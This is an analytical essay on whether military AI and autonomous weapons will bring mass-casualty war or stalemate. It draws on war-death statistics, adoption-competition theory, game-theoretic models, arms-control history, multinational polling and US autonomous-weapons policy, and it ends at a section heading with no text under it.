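# Whether increasingly capable AI and automated weapons lead to mass-casualty war or to stalemate

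## What the question asks, and what counts as stalemate

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for any purpose, from logistics and intelligence to choosing targets and guiding weapons. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel are all building it into their forces, and researchers and campaigners disagree about where this leads. Some fear killing on an enormous scale. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official warned of "devastating consequences for humanity". Others expect stalemate, either because armies will be unable to advance or because governments will not dare to attack. They disagree partly because "stalemate" covers both of these very different situations, and partly because the statistics of war make past experience a poor guide to the worst cases.

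### Autonomous weapons and degrees of human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US military both use nearly this definition, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. So the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when, or where.

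The definition depends on what a weapon does, not how advanced it is. A remotely piloted drone falls outside it if a person chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out. Israel has fielded the Harpy, a drone that homes in on radar signals, since the 1990s. AI widens the range of possible targets to things that emit no radar signal, like tanks and fuel depots, which software has to identify from an image.

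Military writers distinguish three degrees of human control. A human "in the loop" approves each attack. A human "on the loop" supervises a weapon that attacks by itself and can stop it. A human "out of the loop" only activates the system. These are not agreed legal categories, and Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* adds that actual control depends on the weapon's design, how a force uses it and whether an operator can step in before the attack.

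The Cipher Brief argues that when dozens of drones arrive at once, waiting for a person to approve each interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second under rules that people set beforehand. Approval can also involve little scrutiny, even when it formally keeps a human in the loop. Analysts in Gaza reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each target that Israel's Lavender software proposed, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace. The Israeli military disputes the account and, according to Hindustan Times, describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

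Most autonomy in combat in 2026 is narrow. Russian and Ukrainian operators choose a target by video, and software steers the drone through the last seconds, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Drones with such functions appear to be a small share of the millions both sides have launched, though Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) cautions that nobody has reliable totals. Weapons that choose their own targets are rarer. On 6 July 2026, Russian operators sent several drones with no radio link towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators told the New York Times that onboard software selected the object to hit. One drone missed and killed three civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report of a Ukrainian test, around mid-2024, in which drones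 killed soldiers without human oversight. Outside the weapon itself, the United States has used its Maven system, which analyses satellite images to find targets, in strikes on Iran. Any count of autonomous attacks is uncertain because public information often doesn't show how much a person was involved.

### Four outcomes, not two

A mass-casualty conflict is a war that kills at least 100,000 people, counting both soldiers and civilians, and a catastrophic war is one that kills at least ten million. Both thresholds are conventions, useful mainly for distinguishing a border clash from a world war.

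In a battlefield stalemate, the fighting continues, but neither side can take much ground or bring the war to a decisive end. Rivals are in a deterrent stalemate when they do not fight because each expects to lose more than it would gain by attacking. The choice between mass-casualty war and stalemate leaves out the possibility that one side wins.

| Outcome | What happens between the rivals | Can the war kill 100,000 or more? | Example |
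|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty conflict | They fight, with any result | Yes, by definition | Second World War |
| Battlefield stalemate | They fight, and neither can force a decision | Yes | Western Front, 1915 to 1917 |
| Deterrent stalemate | They do not fight each other | Not while it holds | United States and Soviet Union in the Cold War |
| One-sided victory | One defeats the other, or the other yields under threat | Yes, but it need not | Gulf War of 1991 |

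The categories overlap because the first measures a war's casualties and the other three describe how the contest stands. On the Western Front, the line of trenches through Belgium and France, years of offensives moved the armies very little. It was as complete a stalemate as any in modern war, and it also killed people on a mass scale. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, use a middle estimate of about 15.4 million dead for the First World War as a whole, including civilians and all fronts. The deadlock did not limit the deaths, because neither side could win or would settle, and both kept sending men. The Second World War, by contrast, ended in a decisive victory and killed several times as many people.

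In its more hopeful sense, "stalemate" means something like the Cold War, in which the superpowers never fought each other directly. The usual explanation is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a surprise attack. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the risk of direct war stayed high throughout and was managed successfully, though sometimes only barely. A deterrent stalemate between great powers can also coexist with mass-casualty wars in other countries. In Afghanistan, where the Soviet Union supported the government and the United States armed the rebels, the fighting killed around 30,000 people a year before 1990.

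One-sided victory matters because both kinds of stalemate require rivals who are roughly matched, or at least able to hurt each other badly. A power far enough ahead in military AI might not face such a rival. Its victory could be quick, with few deaths, or it could follow a long slaughter, so one-sided victory does not imply a particular death toll.

### How likely a war is, and how deadly

Expected deaths equal the chance that a war breaks out times the average number of people it kills. These two numbers can move in opposite directions. Suppose that a pair of rivals has a 10% chance of going to war in any year and that such a war would kill 50,000 people. The expected toll is 0.10 × 50,000, or 5,000 deaths a year. Now suppose that new weapons make war so dangerous that the chance falls to 2%, but a war would kill a million people. The expected toll is then 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000 deaths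 a year, four times as many as before, even though war is one-fifth as likely.

| Invented case | Chance of war per year | Deaths if war comes | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small wars | 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Rare large wars | 2% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Rare wars, nearly all small | 2% | 50,000 in 19 wars out of 20; 10 million in the other | 10,950 |

In the bottom row, wars are rarer and nineteen in twenty are no worse than before, but the expected toll has more than doubled because one in twenty kills ten million people. A war that large happens on average once in a thousand years (a 2% annual chance of war multiplied by one in twenty). People living under those odds would probably see several generations of improvement, but they would be wrong to conclude that the danger had shrunk.

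The opposite is equally possible, since machines that replace soldiers could make wars more common but each one less deadly. An argument that AI deters attack is only about how often wars happen, and an argument that it makes strikes more precise is mainly about how many people die in each war, so neither settles the expected death toll.

### The heavy tail of war deaths

Real wars resemble the bottom row of the table more than the other two. Their deaths are heavy-tailed, which means that the largest values lie so far above the typical ones that a few wars account for most of the total. In the Correlates of War data, a standard record of wars since the early nineteenth century, the median war between states killed 7,900 people in battle and the Second World War 16.6 million, as Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) report in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*. One war equals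 about 2,100 median ones. (Battle deaths leave out most civilians. With civilians included, Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate for the Second World War is 73 million.)

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist, proposed in the mid-twentieth century that war sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x* raised to the power −α. Clauset tested this with modern methods on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He restated the results in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which reports that the power law fits wars above about 7,000 battle deaths, with α around 1.53. The chance that a war exceeds a given size is then proportional to that size raised to the power −0.53, so a war ten times as deadly is about 3.4 times as rare. Each tenfold step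 up the scale therefore adds roughly three times as many deaths to the total as the step below it. On the same curve, about one interstate war in eight exceeds 100,000 battle deaths.

Clauset uses height to show how strange such a distribution is. If Americans' heights followed a power law with today's average, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people in random order would find many tiny people in a row and might believe that giants had died out.

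Most large wars begin as smaller ones. Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared each year's battle deaths with the previous year's for wars from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold or even hundredfold rise was about as likely as a fall of the same proportion. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, while wars between states carried a persistent risk of further escalation. The sample included only 22 interstate wars, but the evidence suggests that how a war starts is a poor guide to how many people it will kill.

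All this makes the "long peace" since 1945, in which large wars have been scarce and great powers have fought no general war, less reassuring. Clauset defined large wars as the top quarter by size, those with more than 26,625 battle deaths. They began once every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, and once every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. This drop could be due to chance. When he simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, 62% of them contained a spell at least as long and as quiet as the post-war one. At the post-war rate, the lull would have to last about another century beyond 2003 to be distinguishable from chance by the usual statistical standard. Under the no-change model, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years.

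At that rate, the chance of seeing no war of that size in the eighty years since 1945 would be about 61% by luck alone. If some lasting change had made such wars impossible, the chance would be 100%. The absence of such a war therefore favours a lasting change by roughly 1.6 to 1, which would raise someone's confidence in that explanation from 50% to about 62%. This is weak evidence, and the rate itself depends heavily on a single war.

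Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the frequency of large wars over the last 500 years, using a record of 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. They estimated that the true average toll of a war is at least 1.5 times the average in the record, because the worst wars that the distribution allows are so rare that most have not happened yet. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued in his book *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars between states have become neither more nor less frequent since 1816. In an article from the university's Mershon Center, he attributed any apparent decline to luck.

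The view that war has declined does have some support. Steven Pinker, the psychologist who did most to popularise the idea that violence has declined, measures deaths against world population, which makes recent wars look smaller. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that this method would show a decline even if wars had not changed. A more serious limit on the evidence against a decline is that large wars are few, and a test on few cases can easily miss a real change. Clauset himself concludes only that any change since 1945 cannot have been dramatic. Reiter (2020), in *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, accepted much of Braumoeller's reading but argued that trade, mediation and international institutions do restrain war. He also pointed to seventeen years almost without interstate war, the longest such period since before Napoleon, which ended two years later with Russia's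 full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose definitions most researchers use, recorded 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most in a series that goes back to 1946. Thirteen were wars, meaning they caused at least 1,000 battle deaths that year. Eight of the 65 were between states, up from two in 2023 and also a record. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). Some 76,500 of them died in one-sided violence against civilians, especially in Sudan. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) survey based on the same data, puts the total at more than 255,000. A PRIO news item puts it at 245,000, up from 188,000 in 2024.

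Even within that one year, the distribution of deaths had a heavy tail. Of the 65 conflicts, the war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people, about 62% of all battle deaths. The Uppsala researchers sort deaths by who fought whom rather than by weapon, so the totals include no separate figure for military AI.

The main optimistic claim is that AI and cheap automated weapons will make attackers' losses so heavy and their chances of success so low that rivals will either deadlock on the battlefield or be deterred from starting a war. The main pessimistic claim is that competition will push armed forces to hand more and more decisions to fast, poorly understood machines, making wars easier to start, harder to stop and capable of killing far more people.

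## Whether military advantage makes adoption inevitable

The fear that competition will push armed forces into handing decisions to machines rests on a general argument about technology and war. If it is right, what voters, soldiers and ministers would prefer makes little difference. For military AI, it has five premises:

1. AI gives an armed force a real military advantage.
2. Rivals can obtain the technology.
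3. A state that abstains while its rivals adopt loses security.
4. States put security above their other preferences.
5. No state can verify that its rivals are holding back.

If all five premises hold, every state that can adopt military AI will do so, including states that would prefer a world without it. Most of the dispute is about whether the premises are true and what the conclusion covers. Adopting military AI includes both using it to schedule a navy's repairs and deploying missiles that choose their own targets.

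### Imitation and selection

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the idea its best-known form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). No world government protects states from each other, so each has to protect itself, and those that do it badly suffer. Waltz therefore expected rivals to copy the military innovations of the most successful state. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1871, for instance, other European armies copied its general staff and conscription system. Waltz was describing a tendency and did not claim that every state would always follow it.

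Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, turned this into a general theory of technology, which he named "military-economic adaptationism" in 2015. It holds that economic and military competition keep societies on a narrow range of technological paths, because a group that passes up a useful technology must either adopt it later or lose resources to groups that already have. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe recalled a well-known saying that technology merely opens a door, and replied that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

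Under the theory, a technology can spread without making people better off. Dafoe mentions farming, which spread even though it seems to have left the typical person less healthy for thousands of years. Military AI could spread in the same way and leave every government worse off than if none had adopted it.

Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this kind of reasoning. When they study an invention closely, they find people with competing designs and interests, and an outcome that could have been different. Some also object that talk of inevitability excuses the people who are making the choices. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right at different scales. People may be free to design a particular machine in many ways, while over centuries and across many societies, competition eliminates groups whose choices put them at a disadvantage. He adds that campaigners need to know where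 competitive pressure is strong, or they will spend their effort where it has no lasting effect.

The pressure his theory describes is weaker where groups compete less, or where a technology has little effect on who wins. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns faced no serious foreign threat for two centuries and let its firearms fall far behind Europe's, then rearmed in a hurry after American warships arrived in 1853. Historians disagree about how deliberate the neglect was. A government also can't infer from a pattern that holds over centuries whether it must field a particular weapon this decade. Conquest has eliminated very few states since 1945, so most of the pressure today comes from fear of falling behind. That fear depends on what governments believe about a weapon as well as on what it can do.

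Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, rejects the idea that autonomous warfare is inevitable. In his newsletter piece *No True Scotland*, he collects examples of premodern societies whose technology developed in surprising directions, and concludes that more paths are workable than people tend to assume. He also asks whether such cases are relevant to the modern era. They are probably weak evidence today, because rival armies watch each other by satellite and can copy a successful drone within months.

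### Two adoption games

Even if the advantage is real, whether states can hold back together depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Suppose two rivals each decide whether to adopt a military AI system, and each scores the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The table gives two invented sets of scores.

| What the two states do | Temptation game | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 4 each |
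| Only one adopts | 4 for the adopter, 1 for the other | 3 for the adopter, 1 for the other |
| Both adopt | 2 each | 2 each |

In the temptation game, a state always scores one point more by adopting. It scores 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if its rival adopts. So both states adopt and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone can't solve it, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still does best by adopting.

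In the assurance game, a state's best choice depends on what its rival is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and adopting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and above that holding back is better. If a state thinks its rival is 70% likely to hold back, holding back is worth 3.1 and adopting 2.7. At 30%, the values are 1.9 and 2.3. Two states in this game could therefore both adopt weapons that neither wanted, only because each suspected the other would adopt them.

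The games differ in whether a state would rather be the only adopter or have nobody adopt. Being the only adopter is more attractive when the advantage is large and the rival would take a long time to catch up, and less attractive when the system is expensive or prone to accidents.

Detection can turn the temptation game into an assurance game, even if inspections miss some violations. If a restrained rival has a probability *d* of discovering secret adoption early enough to adopt as well, which leaves both with 2, a state that cheats expects 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*. That is less than the 3 from joint restraint when *d* is above 50%. If *d* is 80%, the cheating state expects 2.4 and the restrained state expects 1.8, so restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than 25% likely to hold back.

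Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. They then lower the score for joint racing to 1, because racing makes catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner might not gain control over everyone else. Racing alone now scores no better than joint restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

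This result is weaker than it may seem. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's scoring, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races, so racing is never the worse choice. They treat only the order of the scores as meaningful, and much of their case depends on a separate claim, that a state's choice affects its rival's. Racing can convince a rival that it has to race too, while holding back keeps agreements, inspections and penalties possible. That claim applies equally to weapons, although AGI is a different technology and its supposed prize, domination of all rivals, is far larger than any advantage from a better drone.

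### How large the advantage is, and who can obtain it

The military advantage of AI is hard to estimate because AI has so many uses. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which made many different weapons and services possible. An army might gain a lot from software that steers a drone through jamming and nothing from software that drafts battle plans.

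According to *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023), general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer have arguably changed war more than narrow inventions like the aircraft carrier. But their effects may take a long time to arrive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the same work for the view that countries are unlikely to turn AI advances into military dominance quickly.

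One reason for the delay is that armed forces often know about an innovation for years without being able to use it well. In a 2010 book, Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that adoption depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. The cost includes the price of each unit and depends on whether civilian buyers help pay for the underlying technology. Reorganising tends to be harder for old institutions with fixed ideas of their purpose. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation. Aircraft carriers require both money and extensive reorganisation, so very few navies have operated fleets of them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to rethink how it fights, and Horowitz found that younger groups adopted it more readily than established ones.

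A rival's success puts pressure on a state to respond, but a state that can't afford to copy the rival can look for an ally, develop a countermeasure or stay out of the contest. For military AI, the theory suggests that small drones with commercial chips will spread quickly, even to armed groups, but that few armed forces will manage to connect sensors, software and commanders across a whole force.

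Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks using the technology well matters more than getting it first. In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called the rivalry between the United States and China an "adoption competition" and disputed that it was an arms race in spending. He said AI accounted for only about 1% of the US defence budget. Software is cheap to copy, so that share doesn't measure AI's military importance, but it is far below what one would expect if the Pentagon were putting everything it could into the technology.

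The history of naval aviation supports his point about use. In an earlier analysis, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that both the American and Japanese navies had advanced carriers and aircraft before the Second World War. It attributes the American advantage to how the US Navy organised and used them. When CSET applied the same test to AI, it found that neither the United States nor China had changed its military organisation because of the technology. That was before AI-guided drones became common in Ukraine, so the finding describes an early stage and is weak evidence of how far adoption will eventually go.

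The advantage may also be smaller than a weapon's performance suggests. The American military historian Trevor Dupuy studied how armies absorbed new weapons and found that success since the mid-nineteenth century had depended on good leadership and on coordinating a country's economic, scientific and military efforts. Based on his analysis, The Dupuy Institute expects soldiers to keep finding ways to offset deadlier weapons, so battles will still bring heavy losses and often be indecisive.

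Reliability is another reason for doubt. CSET warned that AI systems can fail outside the conditions of their training and that an enemy can deliberately mislead them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but for some tasks it is still impossible to tell how good they are. Engineers can check an image classifier against what is in the picture, but they can't check software that predicts a surprise nuclear attack against real cases, because no nuclear-armed state has ever suffered one. Scharre recalls a Soviet system of the 1980s, VRYAN, which was meant to estimate the likelihood of an American first strike from signs such as stocks in blood banks. KGB agents filled it with worthless reports because the agency judged them by the information they brought in.

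Armed forces can be badly wrong about what a system is worth. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early "hype periods", when users think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. He adds that militaries are often conservative about new capabilities. Governments may adopt a system that gives them no advantage during a hype period because they believe it gives their rivals one, and may leave a useful system in storage during a trust gap. Scharre says that success on the battlefield is the final test, and that militaries never really know what works until they fight. The war in Ukraine is such a test, so its lessons about drones put more pressure on other armies than any exercise could.

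The premise that rivals can obtain the technology is better supported. Much of what goes into a small autonomous drone is sold commercially. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop well-resourced states from stealing their models, and that catching up with the leader is easier than advancing the frontier. However, easy copying makes being the only adopter less attractive. If rivals can copy a system within a year, the first user gets a year's advantage and then faces the same system itself. The assurance game describes that situation better than the temptation game does. The case for inevitability is therefore strongest for a technology that rivals can copy eventually but not quickly.

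### What a state risks by holding back

A state that abstains does not necessarily lose security, because it may be able to jam an enemy's drones, shoot them down, or rely on allies. A nuclear power can threaten retaliation whatever happens on the battlefield. Horowitz expects that states confident of being able to retaliate after a surprise attack will be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will not let AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons, though these promises are hard to check.

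The best argument that abstaining is dangerous is that machines can react faster than people. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked what the United States should do if its competitors' machines made worse decisions, but faster. Scharre compares the problem to high-frequency trading, where firms had to automate because people could not react within milliseconds. The same pressure applies to an army attacked by a drone swarm, but much less to one choosing which bridge to bomb tomorrow.

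The premise that states put security above everything else is too strong. Every year governments give up some military strength to keep taxes down or fund welfare, and Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948. The argument requires only the weaker claim that states put security first when a threat is serious. This is plausible for Ukraine and Russia, which are at war, and for the United States and China, which are preparing for a possible war. It is much less plausible for countries without powerful enemies.

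Soldiers' own preferences also affect adoption. Scharre notes that cavalry officers were not enthusiastic about tanks, and many senior American officers now want a human to approve attacks, although official US policy does not require it. This attitude, public opinion and the diplomatic talks in Geneva have all slowed the move away from human approval. Scharre doubts that this attitude could last if a war clearly showed that forces without human approval win.

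AI makes the most difference to the premise about verification. An intelligence agency can count ships and tanks, but it can't see how good a rival's algorithms are. Two drones may look identical even though only one needs an operator to pick the target, and a software update can turn one into the other. Behaviour in combat gives some clues, but only after the weapon is in use. For example, a drone with neither a radio link nor a fibre-optic cable cannot be under remote control. Inspectors might learn more by checking records of tests or attacks, if states ever allowed it.

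### When states have given up weapons

States have agreed to give up weapons before, and the results have varied widely.

The ban on blinding lasers has held well. In 1995 a group of states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on a large scale. The states gave up little, because they kept lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs and had many other ways to disable enemy soldiers.

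States have only partly refrained from using chemical weapons. Gas killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use. In the Second World War the main European powers held large stocks but did not use them against each other in battle, partly because each expected retaliation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, and Iraq later used it against Iran, all against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, added inspections, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared. Even so, international investigators held Syria's government, a member since 2013, responsible for an attack with the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

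The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. This fits the inevitability argument, since biological weapons are easy to hide. Yet abstaining did not obviously make the United States less secure. It could still answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and it did not restart its programme when defectors revealed the Soviet one.

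Some arms control agreements collapsed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Each side could check on the other by satellite, because such defences needed large radars and launch sites. The treaty lasted thirty years. By 2002 the balance between the two parties had changed greatly, and the United States was more concerned about missiles from countries that had never signed, such as North Korea, so it withdrew to build defences against them.

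Limits on submarine warfare failed much faster. Under rules that the major naval powers accepted in the 1930s, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until the people on board were safe. But a submarine that surfaced to help them gave up its main protection. Germany abandoned the rules within months of the start of war in 1939. The United States had gone to war with Germany in 1917 largely over unrestricted submarine attacks, but it ordered such attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

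These cases suggest that states give up weapons they don't much want. This explanation fits submarines and blinding lasers, and it may also fit the ABM Treaty, since in 1972 an attacker could overwhelm missile defences more cheaply than a defender could build them. Because governments are more willing to ban weapons of little value, the fact that a treaty holds is not good evidence that it caused the restraint.

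Limited military usefulness doesn't fully explain why states have held back from using chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union evidently thought biological weapons worth a huge investment, and the European armies of the Second World War had trained and equipped themselves to use gas. Gas drifts with the wind and slows an attacker's own troops, but fear of retaliation and moral revulsion also affected how useful commanders thought it was. A weapon's value to a state depends partly on how others will respond to it.

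Military AI as a whole is more like the submarine than the blinding laser because it has many uses, some already valuable in war. This is one reason Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. A ban on one use of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons without human approval, could be more like the laser protocol if states conclude that they gain little from that use.

### Adoption without giving up human control

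The United States, Israel, Russia and Ukraine have all used AI in war. This does not make it inevitable that humans will lose control of weapons. That would require armed forces to gain something from removing human control, beyond what they gain from using AI.

The extra gain varies by task. Air defence gains a lot, and warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since the 1980s. People switch these modes on, and according to Scharre they have seldom done so in combat. Even this narrow role has led to accidents, as when Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. When the enemy is jamming a small drone's radio link, software that completes the attack can turn a miss into a hit. A team planning strikes on factories for the following week gains little by cutting out an hour-long human check, and could lose a lot if the software has mistaken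 a school for a factory.

Scharre expects humans to be unable to keep up in more tasks over the coming decades. He imagines thousands of drones on each side reacting to one another along an entire front, with commanders acting like sports coaches who can change the plan but can't intervene in each play. Rodriguez pressed him on whether one country would eventually take humans out of the loop, do better, and force its adversaries to follow. Scharre agreed that this was a serious danger and said he did not know how anyone could limit the speed of war. But he said militaries have choices about how they implement the technology, and that human control would probably still be worth keeping even if AI became better at the thinking.

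One of those choices is to let software act alone within limits that people set beforehand. For example, an air defence system might fire automatically at incoming missiles but need approval to fire at aircraft, or a drone might be allowed to attack tanks only within a given area and during a given hour. Such limits slow a weapon much less than requiring a person to approve every shot. They would also be easier to adopt without knowing what rivals are doing, because an army already wants to keep its weapons from hitting its own troops.

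## Whether public opinion, companies and treaties slow adoption

Even if rivalry pushes armed forces to adopt military AI, voters, suppliers and other governments can resist. According to the strong form of the inevitability argument, their wishes make no difference. That claim matters only where people want something different from what armed forces are doing, and on most uses of military AI they apparently don't.

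### What people in nine countries accept

For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Only the last three uses in the table directly involve killing. Within both the first three and the last three, the software does progressively more by itself.

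| Average rating of each use | UK | US | Germany | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.40 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.33 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.36 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.38 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.28 |
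| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous weapon in the last row had the lowest average support of the six uses in all nine countries, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. It scored 4.22 in Finland, 4.42 in France, 4.65 in Italy and 4.87 in Spain. Across all six uses, average support was highest in China, at 5.39, and lowest in Britain, at 4.61.

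Opinions varied widely around these averages. American ratings of the autonomous weapon had a standard deviation of 1.97, about the same as if equal numbers of people had chosen each point on the scale, and 221 of the 1,000 Americans did not rate it. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support, so two Germans picked at random would typically differ far more than the average German and the average American.

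People's general view of AI was the best predictor of their support for military AI. Support was 0.45 points higher among respondents who rated AI's benefits to society one point higher, with the other factors in the model held constant. It was 0.17 points higher among those who were one point more willing to use military force. Moral opposition to machines that kill predicted lower ratings for the autonomous weapon but had almost no relationship with average support for the six uses, so the objection evidently doesn't extend to software that reads satellite images.

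Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use, by 0.10 of a point for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents may fear what rivals will do with such a powerful technology and want their own side to have it too. Alternatively, people who expect AI to change the world may rate both its benefits and its risks highly. Some people may also tend to choose high numbers whatever the question, which would help explain the unexpected finding that people with more confidence in international rules were more favourable to military AI. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't distinguish between these explanations, and the result is weak evidence that fear of AI makes people support its military use.

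The sample also excludes Ukraine, Russia and Israel, three of the countries with the most experience of these weapons in war.

### Why the polls disagree

Older polls found much more opposition. Ipsos ran several for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty. In late 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, and two years later 62% did in 28 countries.

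The difference in wording probably accounts for part of the gap. The campaign's respondents read that these weapons, unlike existing drones, select and attack targets without human intervention, and said whether they supported or opposed using them. Respondents to the 2026 poll judged a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield". This wording leaves out two common worries, that the weapon will kill civilians and that an aggressor will use it. The polls also differed in their countries, dates and answer scales, so nobody can say exactly how much the wording mattered.

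In the 2026 survey, Americans' average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control was 6.05 out of 7, yet the same sample gave 4.31 to a weapon that does just that. In Taiwan the two figures were 5.71 and 5.06. These answers are hard to reconcile if taken literally. Many people seem to hold a firm principle but make exceptions when they imagine a particular enemy. Campaigners against such weapons and arms manufacturers could therefore both honestly cite the survey in their favor.

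In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz objected that earlier polls had asked Americans about autonomous weapons without any context. He ran two experiments that described different circumstances to randomly assigned groups, so differences between the groups' answers can be attributed to the circumstances, which an ordinary poll can't establish. Support for developing the weapons rose when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People were also more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

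In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) distinguish people with a moral conviction against taking humans out of life-and-death decisions from people whose opposition depends on how well they expect the weapons to work. The second kind of opposition could disappear if a rival used the weapons successfully in battle. This kind of public opinion would support restraint while rivals held back and adoption once they had adopted the weapons, much as a state's own calculation does in the assurance game.

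### The American policy on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve every attack, though people often assume that it does. Someone who decides where, when and against what to activate a weapon may satisfy the rule without approving each target.

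The main safeguard is a review. Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces field them, and the weapons have to pass realistic tests. Some systems don't need this review, such as supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive it when there is an urgent military need.

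The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023, and that version was still in force at the start of 2026. But it is internal policy, so the department's leaders can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress could write firmer limits into the annual defence policy bill. The House of Representatives passed its version of the bill in 2026 by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not voted on its own by November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

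### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

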